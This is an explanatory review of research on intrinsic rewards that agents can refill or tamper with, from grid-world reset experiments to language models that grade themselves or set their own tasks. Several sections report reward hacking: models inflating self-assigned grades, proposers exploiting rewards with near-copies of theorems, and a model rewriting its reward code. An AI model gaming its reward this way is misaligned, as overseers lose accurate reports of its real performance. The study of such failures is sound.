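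The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched it to a random channel. If a television has 32 equally likely channels, each switch brings 5 bits of surprise, however often the agent has switched before. The television slowed learning "drastically", although in long runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently. The paper shows the slowdown in learning curves but gives no single figure for it.

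The agent predicted a compressed summary of each image instead of the image itself, and the team tried two kinds of summary. One came from a fixed network with random weights, and the other from a network trained to work out which action the agent had taken from the images before and after a step. The second summary should keep only what the agent controls, so it should leave out things like leaves moving in the wind. But nothing in its training leads it to drop a screen that changes when the agent presses a button. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) calls the extra action a "remote control" and concludes that this kind of curiosity is vulnerable to noise that depends on the agent's own actions.

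Burda and colleagues built the trap on purpose because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games. The result shows that a source of noise under the agent's control can delay learning, but not how often an agent would encounter one. It also doesn't show whether the agent was making a mistake. Prediction error can add up without limit over time, so an agent that stays with the television may collect more reward than it would by finding the goal.

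### A reward with a ceiling

*Satisfied, Not Solving*, by Chase Metoyer, avoids this ambiguity by using a homeostatic reward with a provable maximum. Metoyer tested agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and has seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. If it succeeds at step t, it earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9·t/T, where T is the step limit.

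The agent also has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts an episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, and a pickup or a change to a door empties the matching need completely. As in the homeostatic formula given earlier, the intrinsic reward is the fall in the total drive D, here with every weight equal to 1:

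D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

In half of the main comparison, Metoyer allowed input tampering by turning the idle seventh action into a reset that sets all three needs to zero. Resetting on the first step gives the agent a reward equal to the whole starting drive, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Later resets give very little reward. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each need reaches 0.0625 ten steps after a reset, and the drive is about 0.012. A second reset at that point gives a reward of about 0.012, which only cancels the small negative rewards the agent received while the needs were growing.

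The same thing happens over a whole episode. The discounted intrinsic return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Without discounting, all the middle terms cancel and only the first drive minus the last remains. With discounting, each middle term is subtracted at one step and added back at the next with a slightly smaller weight. For an episode of T steps, this leaves

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^(T−2)·D_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)·D_T

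The drive is never negative, so the terms after D₀ can only lower the total, and G cannot exceed 0.75. This bound still holds if there is a reset, which only sets one of the drives to zero. An agent that fails the task gets no task reward, so its total return for the episode is at most 0.75, however often it presses.

### Two successful runs out of eighty

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO for 2 million steps per run. He counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes during the last tenth of training. In DoorKey, he varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO used advantage normalisation. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent expected, and normalisation rescales these values to a common spread within each batch of experience.

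| Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In KeyCorridor, agents solved the task in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 runs with it. Metoyer had predicted six successes, so the effect was larger than he expected.

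Part of the damage could come from lost guidance. Without a reset, the first pickup in DoorKey gives a reward of at least 0.25, which steers the agent towards the key. Soon after a reset, the same pickup gives almost none. But lost guidance cannot explain all the damage, because agents with no intrinsic reward did better than agents with a reward they could fill. In DoorKey with normalisation, the task reward alone was enough in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with the reset and slowly growing needs. In KeyCorridor, the task reward alone was enough in all 20 runs.

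Without normalisation, agents with only the task reward never learned DoorKey. In those settings, therefore, the loss of guidance might explain the whole failure.

### Solving the task would have paid more

Pressing did not earn more reward than doing the task, so that cannot explain why the agents gave the task up. Metoyer took 200 layouts of each task, found the shortest solution to each layout by exhaustive search, and added up both kinds of reward along that solution. In DoorKey, the shortest solutions took between 9 and 26 steps, with a median of 17. An agent that resets its needs at once and then finishes in 17 steps gets a task reward of about 0.98, which discounting reduces to 0.83. With nearly 0.75 from the needs, its total is about 1.55.

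In every setting where Metoyer trained agents with the reset, the best plan of this kind earned at least 1.462 on every layout he checked. When he replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, they typically earned about 0.7. They collected 93–96% of the maximum intrinsic return but less than half of the total return available.

The best plans used the reset once or twice and still solved the task. An incentive analysis like that of Everitt and colleagues would correctly predict that the agent has a reason to tamper, but not that it would fail the task, because the reward does not favour failing. Metoyer's main finding is therefore about the learning algorithm, which did much worse than was possible under that reward.

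He did this calculation after the experiments, on a sample of layouts, and it assumes an agent that sees the whole grid. The trained agents saw only part of it. However, agents with the same limited view solved most runs when they had no reset, so the limited view does not explain the difference.

The agents' behaviour does not look like an obsession with the reset button either. An agent that picks among seven actions at random presses reset on 14.3% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it less often than a random agent would, on 6.1% of steps with normalisation and 9.6% without. When needs grew faster, they pressed it more often, on 27.0% of steps with normalisation and 18.9% without. The trained agents got the key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit.

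In the four settings with a reset, the agents' choices also stayed close to random. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy's choices are, and with seven actions its maximum is ln 7, or 1.946. Median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 in these settings, and between 0.07 and 1.14 in those without a reset. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO "fails to learn the task" rather than that it learns to tamper. All 80 runs met his own threshold for tampering, but that threshold was one press per episode, and an agent acting at random makes about 91 presses in 640 steps.

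Most of the agents failed without first learning the task. All but one of the 80 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before their success rate fell.

### Why would a learner get stuck there?

Metoyer has an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random already presses reset about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low. When needs grow by 1/160 per step, a rough calculation from the formula puts this agent's discounted intrinsic return at about 0.7, close to the ceiling of 0.75, so learning when to press can add only about 0.05. The agents do seem to have learned when to press, because their rate of pressing rose early in training and then settled at a level that depended on how fast the needs grew.

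Solving the task would add far more reward than pressing, but an agent acting at random seldom reaches the goal, whereas every press changes the reward at once. Metoyer suggests that normalisation makes this worse, because the frequent rewards from pressing set the scale against which PPO weighs the occasional success. His data cannot confirm this, because with normalisation off the agents still failed, but so did those that had only the task reward.

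Another possible cause is a setting he kept fixed: his version of PPO includes a small bonus for keeping choices random, which helps an agent explore. When a random policy already collects most of the intrinsic reward, the agent has little incentive to give up that bonus by becoming less random. The policies ended close to maximum randomness, so a run with a smaller bonus would be one of the most useful further experiments.

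### A price on the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a penalty for each press from the training reward but measured success as usual. In this experiment, needs grew by 1/160 per step and normalisation was on.

| Price per press | Solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Success rate averaged over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
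| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | — | 0.90 |

Raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the median episode from 627 steps to 35. Metoyer had expected the 0.1 penalty to fail and predicted only three successes. At 0.1, the agent still learned more slowly than without the reset, and in 7 of the 20 runs it still averaged at least one press per episode.

A small calculation suggests why the change happens in that range. Over a long episode, random pressing amounts to about 14 presses after discounting. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the total penalty is 0.14, so the agent still keeps more than 0.5 of its intrinsic return. With a penalty of 0.1, the total is 1.4, about twice what the agent earns from the presses, so it has a strong reason to stop acting at random.

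Metoyer compares the results with a different threshold. He calculated that, on a smaller grid, the best possible policy stops using the reset when the penalty for using it exceeds 0.0114. The calculation left out the need for new views, so the threshold in the full task may be higher. He tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so we can't distinguish the two thresholds from his results.

The penalty on the reset action worked because there was only one such action and Metoyer knew which one. The penalty also had to exceed a threshold. At 0.01, the agents used the reset action less often than they did with no penalty, but they still failed in 17 of 20 runs.

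### Farming a need, and the value of refilling it

Agents sometimes refilled their reward without any reset by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, because each pickup relieved the need to pick things up. Metoyer calls this farming. In DoorKey with normalisation, no runs ended in farming when the needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

Farming scored poorly because the other two needs stayed near their maximum. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farming agents averaged a discounted total of −0.94 per episode, although a solution scoring at least 0.97 existed on every layout. Metoyer suspected that the habit formed before the agents first found the goal. To test this, he started some agents in the goal's room early in training, but 10 of 20 still ended up farming, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. With normalisation off, farming disappeared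 from DoorKey. In KeyCorridor it appeared briefly and died out.

Metoyer tested a different reward, with no ceiling, that gave a fixed bonus for every event, including repeats. All 20 agents exploited it through repeated pickups, about 297 per episode, even though normalisation was off.

In one comparison, a drive that recovers did not significantly change how soon agents first solved DoorKey. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step took a median of 311,832 steps, and those whose needs never grew back took 283,424. When Metoyer left only the need for new views, the agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with slow growth and in none with faster growth. Agents with a novelty bonus that counted views within each episode solved it in 17.

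The needs therefore seem to have helped mainly by rewarding the agent's first contact with keys and doors. But an agent only has to learn DoorKey once, so the comparison cannot show whether needs that refill would help in a world that keeps changing, where an agent would have the most use for them.

### How reliable are these results?

The difference in the central comparison is hard to attribute to chance, since 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. Metoyer had also predicted the direction of the effect before training. But the evidence comes from preprints by a single author and covers two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings.

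The results in *Satisfied, Not Solving* did not support nine of its 23 hypotheses, including a formula for when agents would farm, the idea that agents learn faster when their needs refill, and the prediction that farming would spread to KeyCorridor. Metoyer reports each failure and changed his account in response to some of them, so his explanations deserve less confidence than the main result. He wrote down his predictions before most rounds of training and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files, but he supplied the timestamps himself and outsiders cannot verify them. The software also missed door events in the first episode of each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment, with an unknown effect on learning.

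The experiments are easy to repeat because the code is public and the four main rounds took about 13 hours on one computer without a graphics processor.

### A searched reward fails in the same way

In the follow-up, Metoyer asked whether the four-need reward his evolutionary search had chosen would hold up better than one he had designed himself. He measured learning by the success rate averaged over training, which he calls the area, so an area of 1 would mean success from the start.

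The selected reward did help on a version of KeyCorridor, the task kept out of the search. Its mean area there was 0.457, compared with 0.004 for the task reward alone and 0.768 for the reward designed around that task.

Metoyer then trained new agents with the selected reward on DoorKey, with and without a free reset. The free reset lowered the mean area from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of solved runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. In separate runs, agents with only the task reward had an area of 0.286, so with the free reset, adding the selected reward was worse than using the task reward alone.

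The reset gave the agents almost nothing in exchange, raising their average intrinsic return per episode only from 0.592 to 0.637, just below the ceiling of 0.640. The reward's design probably made the loss of guidance worse. Three of the four needs never grow back within an episode, and together they make up about 0.50 of the 0.64. One press at the start gives the agent all of that reward, so picking up the key or opening the door later in the episode adds nothing.

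No candidate could use a reset during the search, so the search could not favour a reward that resists one. Metoyer predicted the collapse, reasoning that a reset at the start would yield a positive reward. He published the full plan in a public repository before the search began, which makes this test firmer than those in the first paper. But the test used the same algorithm and one of the same tasks, so it is not an independent replication.

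### Forgetting that brings old rewards back

An agent can also regain intrinsic reward without any special action. If a neural network computes the reward, the network can forget what it has learned, which makes familiar places look new. *Never Forget* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. A curious agent improved at first, but after about 10 million steps its performance dropped sharply and its curiosity reward suddenly rose. The researchers concluded that the agent had begun to mistake familiar places for new ones.

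They blamed the difficulty of predicting a whole next frame from the current frame and the action, so they instead based the reward on how well a network could estimate the movement between two consecutive images. Agents with this reward did not show the same drop. The new reward measured something different, so the comparison does not isolate forgetting as the cause.

Hwang and colleagues used random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network's error is the intrinsic reward, and it should be small for images that network has often seen. In the Atari game *Jamesbond*, the reward for the opening image rose during training, although it should have fallen because every episode opens with the same image.

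As an agent improves, its episodes get longer, so the network trains on more later scenes between one view of the opening and the next. To test whether this could be the cause, the team built a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had its own random pattern. The agent started in the centre, moved at random and could not return to its starting square until the next episode. The reward for the starting square kept falling when every episode lasted 200 steps, but rose when each episode was 10 steps longer than the one before.

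Forgetting may also weaken one reason an agent has to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues found that curious agents avoided dying in games because death sent them back to a familiar and therefore boring opening. If forgetting makes the opening rewarding again, the agent loses less by dying. Hwang and colleagues measured the curiosity reward at moments just before the agent died in one recorded *Jamesbond* episode, using networks from different stages of training. The reward was lower after 60 million frames than after 20 million, but had risen again by 100 million.

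To see how much forgetting matters, the team used a count bonus, which let them control how much the agent forgot. The task had six rooms in a row, with the goal in the last. At every iteration, they multiplied each visit count by a factor slightly below 1 before adding any new visit. Without forgetting, agents reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. Agents did worse with a factor of 0.9995 and earned almost nothing with 0.999.

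A loss of 0.1% per iteration adds up. If an agent has seen a place 100 times and then stays away, the count falls to 50 after about 700 iterations and to 1 after about 4,600. By then the bonus has risen from 0.1 to 1, as if the place were new. Even if the agent visits at every iteration, the count levels off at 1,000, so the bonus never falls below about 0.03. The experiment had only three runs per setting, and real networks do not forget at a steady rate. Still, the experiment shows how badly a novelty reward that keeps recovering can interfere with a task.

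Their remedy, FARCuriosity, keeps several curiosity networks instead of one. When the prediction error jumps to more than ten times its recent average, the system stores the current network and usually starts a new one. When the agent returns to a similar scene, the system retrieves the old network. In *Jamesbond*, the reward for the opening image levelled off after about 30 million steps, and the average score rose from 2,946 to 13,073. FARCuriosity beat the single network in eight of 16 games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the average score fell from 210 to zero, perhaps because the system split up scenes that were too similar.

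Under this remedy, a new network has learned nothing, so its prediction errors are high and the agent's reward recovers. An agent could in principle seek out surprises to trigger the switch and raise its own reward. Hwang and colleagues found that their system made too many splits in visually uniform games, but they did not study whether agents caused splits to gain reward.

### Has any agent forgotten on purpose?

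None of these experiments shows an agent that forgets in order to restore its reward. In the 10-by-10 grid, the agent moved at random, so it could not have been pursuing anything. In *Jamesbond* and ViZDoom, forgetting was a side effect of training on new scenes. The forgetting also built up over millions of steps, whereas these algorithms mostly learn from rewards that follow an action fairly soon. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Hwang and colleagues used, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value. Such an agent would hardly connect an action with a curiosity reward that recovers much later.

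An action that instantly erases memory would remove this delay, as the reset did in Metoyer's experiments. But his reset emptied the agent's needs and so reduced its drive, whereas wiping a visit counter makes old places attractive again. *Satisfied, Not Solving* lists a novelty reward with a resettable memory among the things it did not test.

That experiment could turn out differently, because a count bonus has no ceiling like the one on homeostatic reward. An agent that alternates between wiping its counter and revisiting a room earns 1 every second step, or about 50 in total after discounting with γ = 0.99. If the bonus has a weight of 0.001, as Metoyer's novelty bonus did, the total is only 0.05, and the agent still does best by solving the task quickly. With a weight of 0.1, the total is about 5, several times the reward for success. The agent would then do best to keep wiping the counter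 and put off the task for as long as possible, so it could fail at the task even if its learning algorithm worked perfectly.

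## Do language models that grade themselves or set their own tasks behave the same way?

A language model first learns from text, and many models then go through reinforcement learning. For example, the model answers a maths problem, a checker scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Designers can add a learning drive to this process by giving extra reward for varied answers, letting the model grade its own work, or letting it write the tasks it trains on.

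In each case the drive is part of the training procedure, and the model itself need not want anything. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards one model for writing maths questions to which a second model gives conflicting answers. The first model's prompt is a request for a new and difficult problem, with no mention of the second model or a reward. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the first model's weights. Those weights may come to encode something like a goal of posing hard questions, but a rising reward doesn't prove that they have.

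### Entropy collapse

Early in training, reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's answers less varied, which lowers their entropy. Researchers call this entropy collapse. If a model gives four different answers equally often, its entropy on that question is 2 bits. If it gives one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

This can stop learning, because many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If it succeeds half the time, the group almost always contains both successes and failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. A success rate of 1% is just as uninformative, and it is worse for the model because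 it rarely produces a correct answer to reinforce.

The loss of variety also affects systems that set their own tasks. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model proposes theorems and another, the solver, tries to prove them. When the solver was trained with the CISPO algorithm, its entropy collapsed rapidly, and it came to solve most problems either every time or never. The proposer earns no reward for either kind of problem, so it had little left to learn from. With a different algorithm, the solver's entropy stayed stable, and the supply of new problems appeared to help. A system that rewards the proposer for problems solved only some of the time therefore needs a solver that keeps varying its attempts.

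One remedy is an entropy bonus, as in Metoyer's version of PPO. The bonus rewards variety whether or not it is useful. Another remedy is to penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

Systems that write their own tasks often use something closer to a count bonus. Huang and colleagues group the questions in each batch by how much wording they share, then subtract a penalty equal to the group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, each question in a group of 32 near-copies loses 0.25, while a question unlike any other loses less than 0.01. Without this penalty, the trained solver's average maths score was 45.8 instead of 49.1. The penalty is calculated separately for each batch, so a question can count as new again in the next one.

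### When the grade is the reward

A model that sets its own reward by grading itself has more direct control over that reward than any agent described so far. David Africa and Hans Ting examined this case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Self-grades are meant to reward good work rather than learning, but the case shows what can happen when an agent chooses its own reward.

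They first derive a condition under which manipulation is the best policy. Rewards range from 0 to 1. One action always produces a reward of 1, whatever the state of the world, and remains available at every step. Honest work produces at most r_task per step on average, where r_task is below 1. An agent that always manipulates gets

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step and manipulates afterwards gets at most

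r_task + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r_task, so manipulating immediately is always better. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, the totals are 10 and 9.8. Metoyer's reset action does not meet this condition because it gives the full reward only once, whereas a model can give itself top marks every time.

To see whether real models learn to manipulate their reward, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small language models, on three tasks. The models had to judge whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, in one of three arms:

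| Arm | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade arms use the same prompts, so comparing them separates the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of being asked for a grade.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade arm rose to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade arm and about 0.55 in the Honest arm. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the Selfgrade arm's inflation, and the rest is overconfidence that was present without any incentive.

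That overconfidence may be smaller than it looks, because the external score for summaries, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference version. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model that grades it highly looks overconfident. This doesn't explain why the external score was lower in the Selfgrade arm, since both arms used the same measure. The score was probably lower because training reinforced the answer and its grade together, which made any highly graded answer more likely, whatever its quality.

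Inflation in the Selfgrade arm was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In the Honest arm, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right in the Selfgrade arm while inflating its grades, so a model can manipulate its reward without giving up the task. This inflation counts as tampering by the earlier criterion.

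### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Designers can compute the grade from the model's behaviour so that the model doesn't control it directly. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each attempt that matches it gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model for assigning high probabilities to its own words. Both approaches use internal signals, as curiosity does. But they reward certainty, whereas most curiosity bonuses encourage an agent to explore what it does not yet know.

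He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. Training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on the true answers in three maths tests, but later accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. The model's entropy also dropped faster than with true answers. The team tuned four training settings across five such rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

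Their explanation is that these rewards sharpen whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let c be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. For a fixed majority answer, the best new policy gives that answer the probability

p′ = p·e^(1/c) / (p·e^(1/c) + 1 − p)

With c = 1, a probability of 0.40 becomes 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Sharpening improves the model's scores if the most common answer is usually right, which accounts for the early gains, but it makes the model more likely to repeat that answer even when it is wrong.

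He and colleagues tested this by training the model on each of 25 problems separately. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong, and in the other three it changed whether the preferred answer was correct. Sharpening can still help on other problems. After training on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model began to solve two others it had previously failed. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoids the collapse.

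How the model fails depends on the reward formula. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so it favours short answers. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-word answer scores about 0.00003. Two other rewards average the model's uncertainty over the answer, and the model lowered that average by repeating itself. The model gains certainty by producing text that is easy to predict, just as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent uses a delusion box to make its observations predictable.

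Labels that a model makes for itself don't always get worse. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a system used some labelled examples and also selected which of its own labels to train on. The accuracy of those labels rose steadily over three rounds.

### Setting one's own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, remove the stock of human-written problems as well. A single language model both proposes and solves programming tasks:

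1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. If the program fails or gives two different outputs, the system discards it.
3. The model tries to predict the output. In other tasks, it has to find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples.
4. The interpreter checks the answer.
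5. The training algorithm updates the model for both proposing and solving.

The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

R-Zero uses a different formula. It has no interpreter, so p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the majority:

r_propose = 1 − 2·|p − ½|

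The table gives both rewards for a task with ten attempts, before any penalties.

| Attempts that match | *Absolute Zero* | *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for tasks that the solver almost never gets right.

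These rewards fade as the solver learns. In *Absolute Zero*, if the solver's success rate on a kind of task rises from one in ten to nine in ten, the proposer's reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the proposer has to find something harder. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the idea to answering questions with a search engine, describes the same cycle, in which the proposer shifts towards complex questions because easy ones earn less reward. This is a self-maintained drive in the sense used here, since the system restores its reward by changing its own goals.

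The reward measures a task's difficulty at a single time, whereas learning progress compares performance at two times. *Absolute Zero* nonetheless presents the reward as an estimate of how much the model would improve by training on the task. Suppose the proposer sets the task of working out whether the 5,000th digit of an enormous number is even. The task passes the checks because the interpreter can calculate the answer and always gives the same output. A model that can't do the calculation guesses right half the time, however long it practises. The task works much like a noisy television, because the proposer goes on earning 0.5 under one formula, and could earn up to 1 under the other, while learning progress averages zero.

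Using one model for both roles could create another problem. If the two rewards were added with equal weight, a task solved once in ten attempts would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 and a task solved nine times in ten would be worth 0.1 + 0.9, so the model would gain nothing by improving. In practice, the algorithm credits each role's output only with that role's reward, which should remove the incentive to fail on purpose.

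In the original tests, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. But most of the gain seems to come from practising on tasks with reliable answers, rather than from rewarding the proposer for finding better tasks. In a test with a different 7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 46.8, and a version that trained only the solver scored 45.4.

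### What degrades over the rounds

R-Zero takes turns training two copies of the same model, a challenger and a solver. In each round, the challenger writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if the most common answer appears three to seven times, and trains the solver on that answer.

A model with 4 billion parameters gained about 6.5 points on maths tests over three rounds, then got worse. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues also tried a version with one model in both roles. Its labels were less accurate from the start, and its score fell after the first round. Both versions below use the 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.6 before training.

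| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The percentages come from checks by another language model, and a separate check with a different model put the third round at 63%. Both checks show a decline. The challenger's reward helps to explain it, because it favours questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and a divided vote is a poor guide to the correct answer. The solver is rewarded for reducing that disagreement, and neither reward depends on whether the answers are correct.

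Bad labels only partly explain the decline. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose diversity or amplify its biases.

*R-Diverse* (2026) offers evidence for the loss of diversity. A challenger can satisfy a rule against repetition by changing the wording of its questions while still testing the same few skills. The paper's remedy encourages variety across rounds and across skills. Models trained this way improved for five rounds, while R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three. *MM-Zero* (2026), a similar system for models that read images, was also still improving in its fifth round, with an average accuracy of 56.6%. Five rounds are too few to tell whether these systems avoid the decline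 or only delay it.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the choice of reward matters less than which tasks enter training. Their model wrote small Python programs and predicted what each would print. One version of the system admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice, while another admitted anything it could parse. The reward for predictions was based either on the interpreter's output or on agreement among 16 attempts.

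With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward. Rewarding agreement made things worse because, once the solver had settled on a consensus, ambiguous programs earned more reward than clean ones. All 16 attempts could agree on an answer to a question that had no correct one. After about 200 steps, the model was receiving almost full reward even though nearly all its answers were wrong.

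To test whether ambiguity in Python was responsible, Pu and colleagues built a tiny programming language in which every program returns one definite number. Solvers rewarded for correct answers without the filter stayed near their starting accuracy of 53%, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Rewarding agreement can therefore fail even when every question has an answer.

A partial leak in the filter did damage that was hard to see. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its real accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test tasks did not collapse until the leak reached about 40%.

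Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, but it is doubtful that this holds in general. He and colleagues' models collapsed under majority voting on an existing set of maths problems, where ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause. The results may differ because of the length of training or the tasks, since a system that writes new programs does not train repeatedly on the same ones. An external check of answers as well as tasks is more reliable. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a formal verifier checks whether each program is correct, and the model improved steadily over several rounds.

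### Paying for estimated progress

If difficulty is a poor substitute for learning progress, a system could measure learning progress directly. The SOAR method trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks, tests the copy on reference problems, and rewards the proposer for the gain in accuracy. This gain is close to the definition of learning progress, but measuring it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that 20 steps of its SOAR reimplementation took 109 hours of GPU time.

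CompassPlay estimates the gain without training a copy. It calculates the directions in which a proposed task and a set of reference problems would each change the solver's weights. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A difficulty reward would be equal for two tasks that the solver gets right half the time, but CompassPlay gives a higher reward to the one that helps with the reference problems. The system can run 200 steps in about 95 hours.

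With a 7-billion-parameter coding model and 32 reference maths problems, this reward beat the *Absolute Zero* reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on maths, averaged over three runs each. The maths results varied between runs by more than this difference, so the advantage is uncertain. A single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0 on maths, slightly above the 47.7 for the *Absolute Zero* reward. This is further evidence that rewarding a proposer for difficulty adds little by itself.

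A second experiment exposed a way to exploit the new reward. The proposer wrote theorems based on one the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof of that starting theorem served as the reference. A copy of the starting theorem has a similar proof, so it gets a high reward without introducing anything new. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had dropped below 1% by iteration 40.

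The remedy multiplies the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words and symbols that the two statements have in common. A proposal with an overlap of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its reward. This suppressed the copying, and the system proved as many theorems as it did under the difficulty reward in 40% less computing time, although the comparison used only one run per method. In the coding experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it couldn't copy them.

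*G-Zero* (2026) guards against a similar problem. Its proposer writes a question and a hint, and earns reward according to how far the hint shifts another model's answer. A long hint could cause a large shift without being useful, so *G-Zero* deducts 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200. It also penalises near-duplicate questions. These penalties address exploits that the designers foresaw, but CompassPlay's renamed theorems suggest that a proposer can easily find others.

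### Tampering with an outside reward

Before these experiments, the best-known study of reward tampering in language models was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model rewrote the code in far fewer than 1% of trials, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. Africa and Ting later found that manipulation becomes routine when training rewards it directly, even in small models and within 500 rounds.

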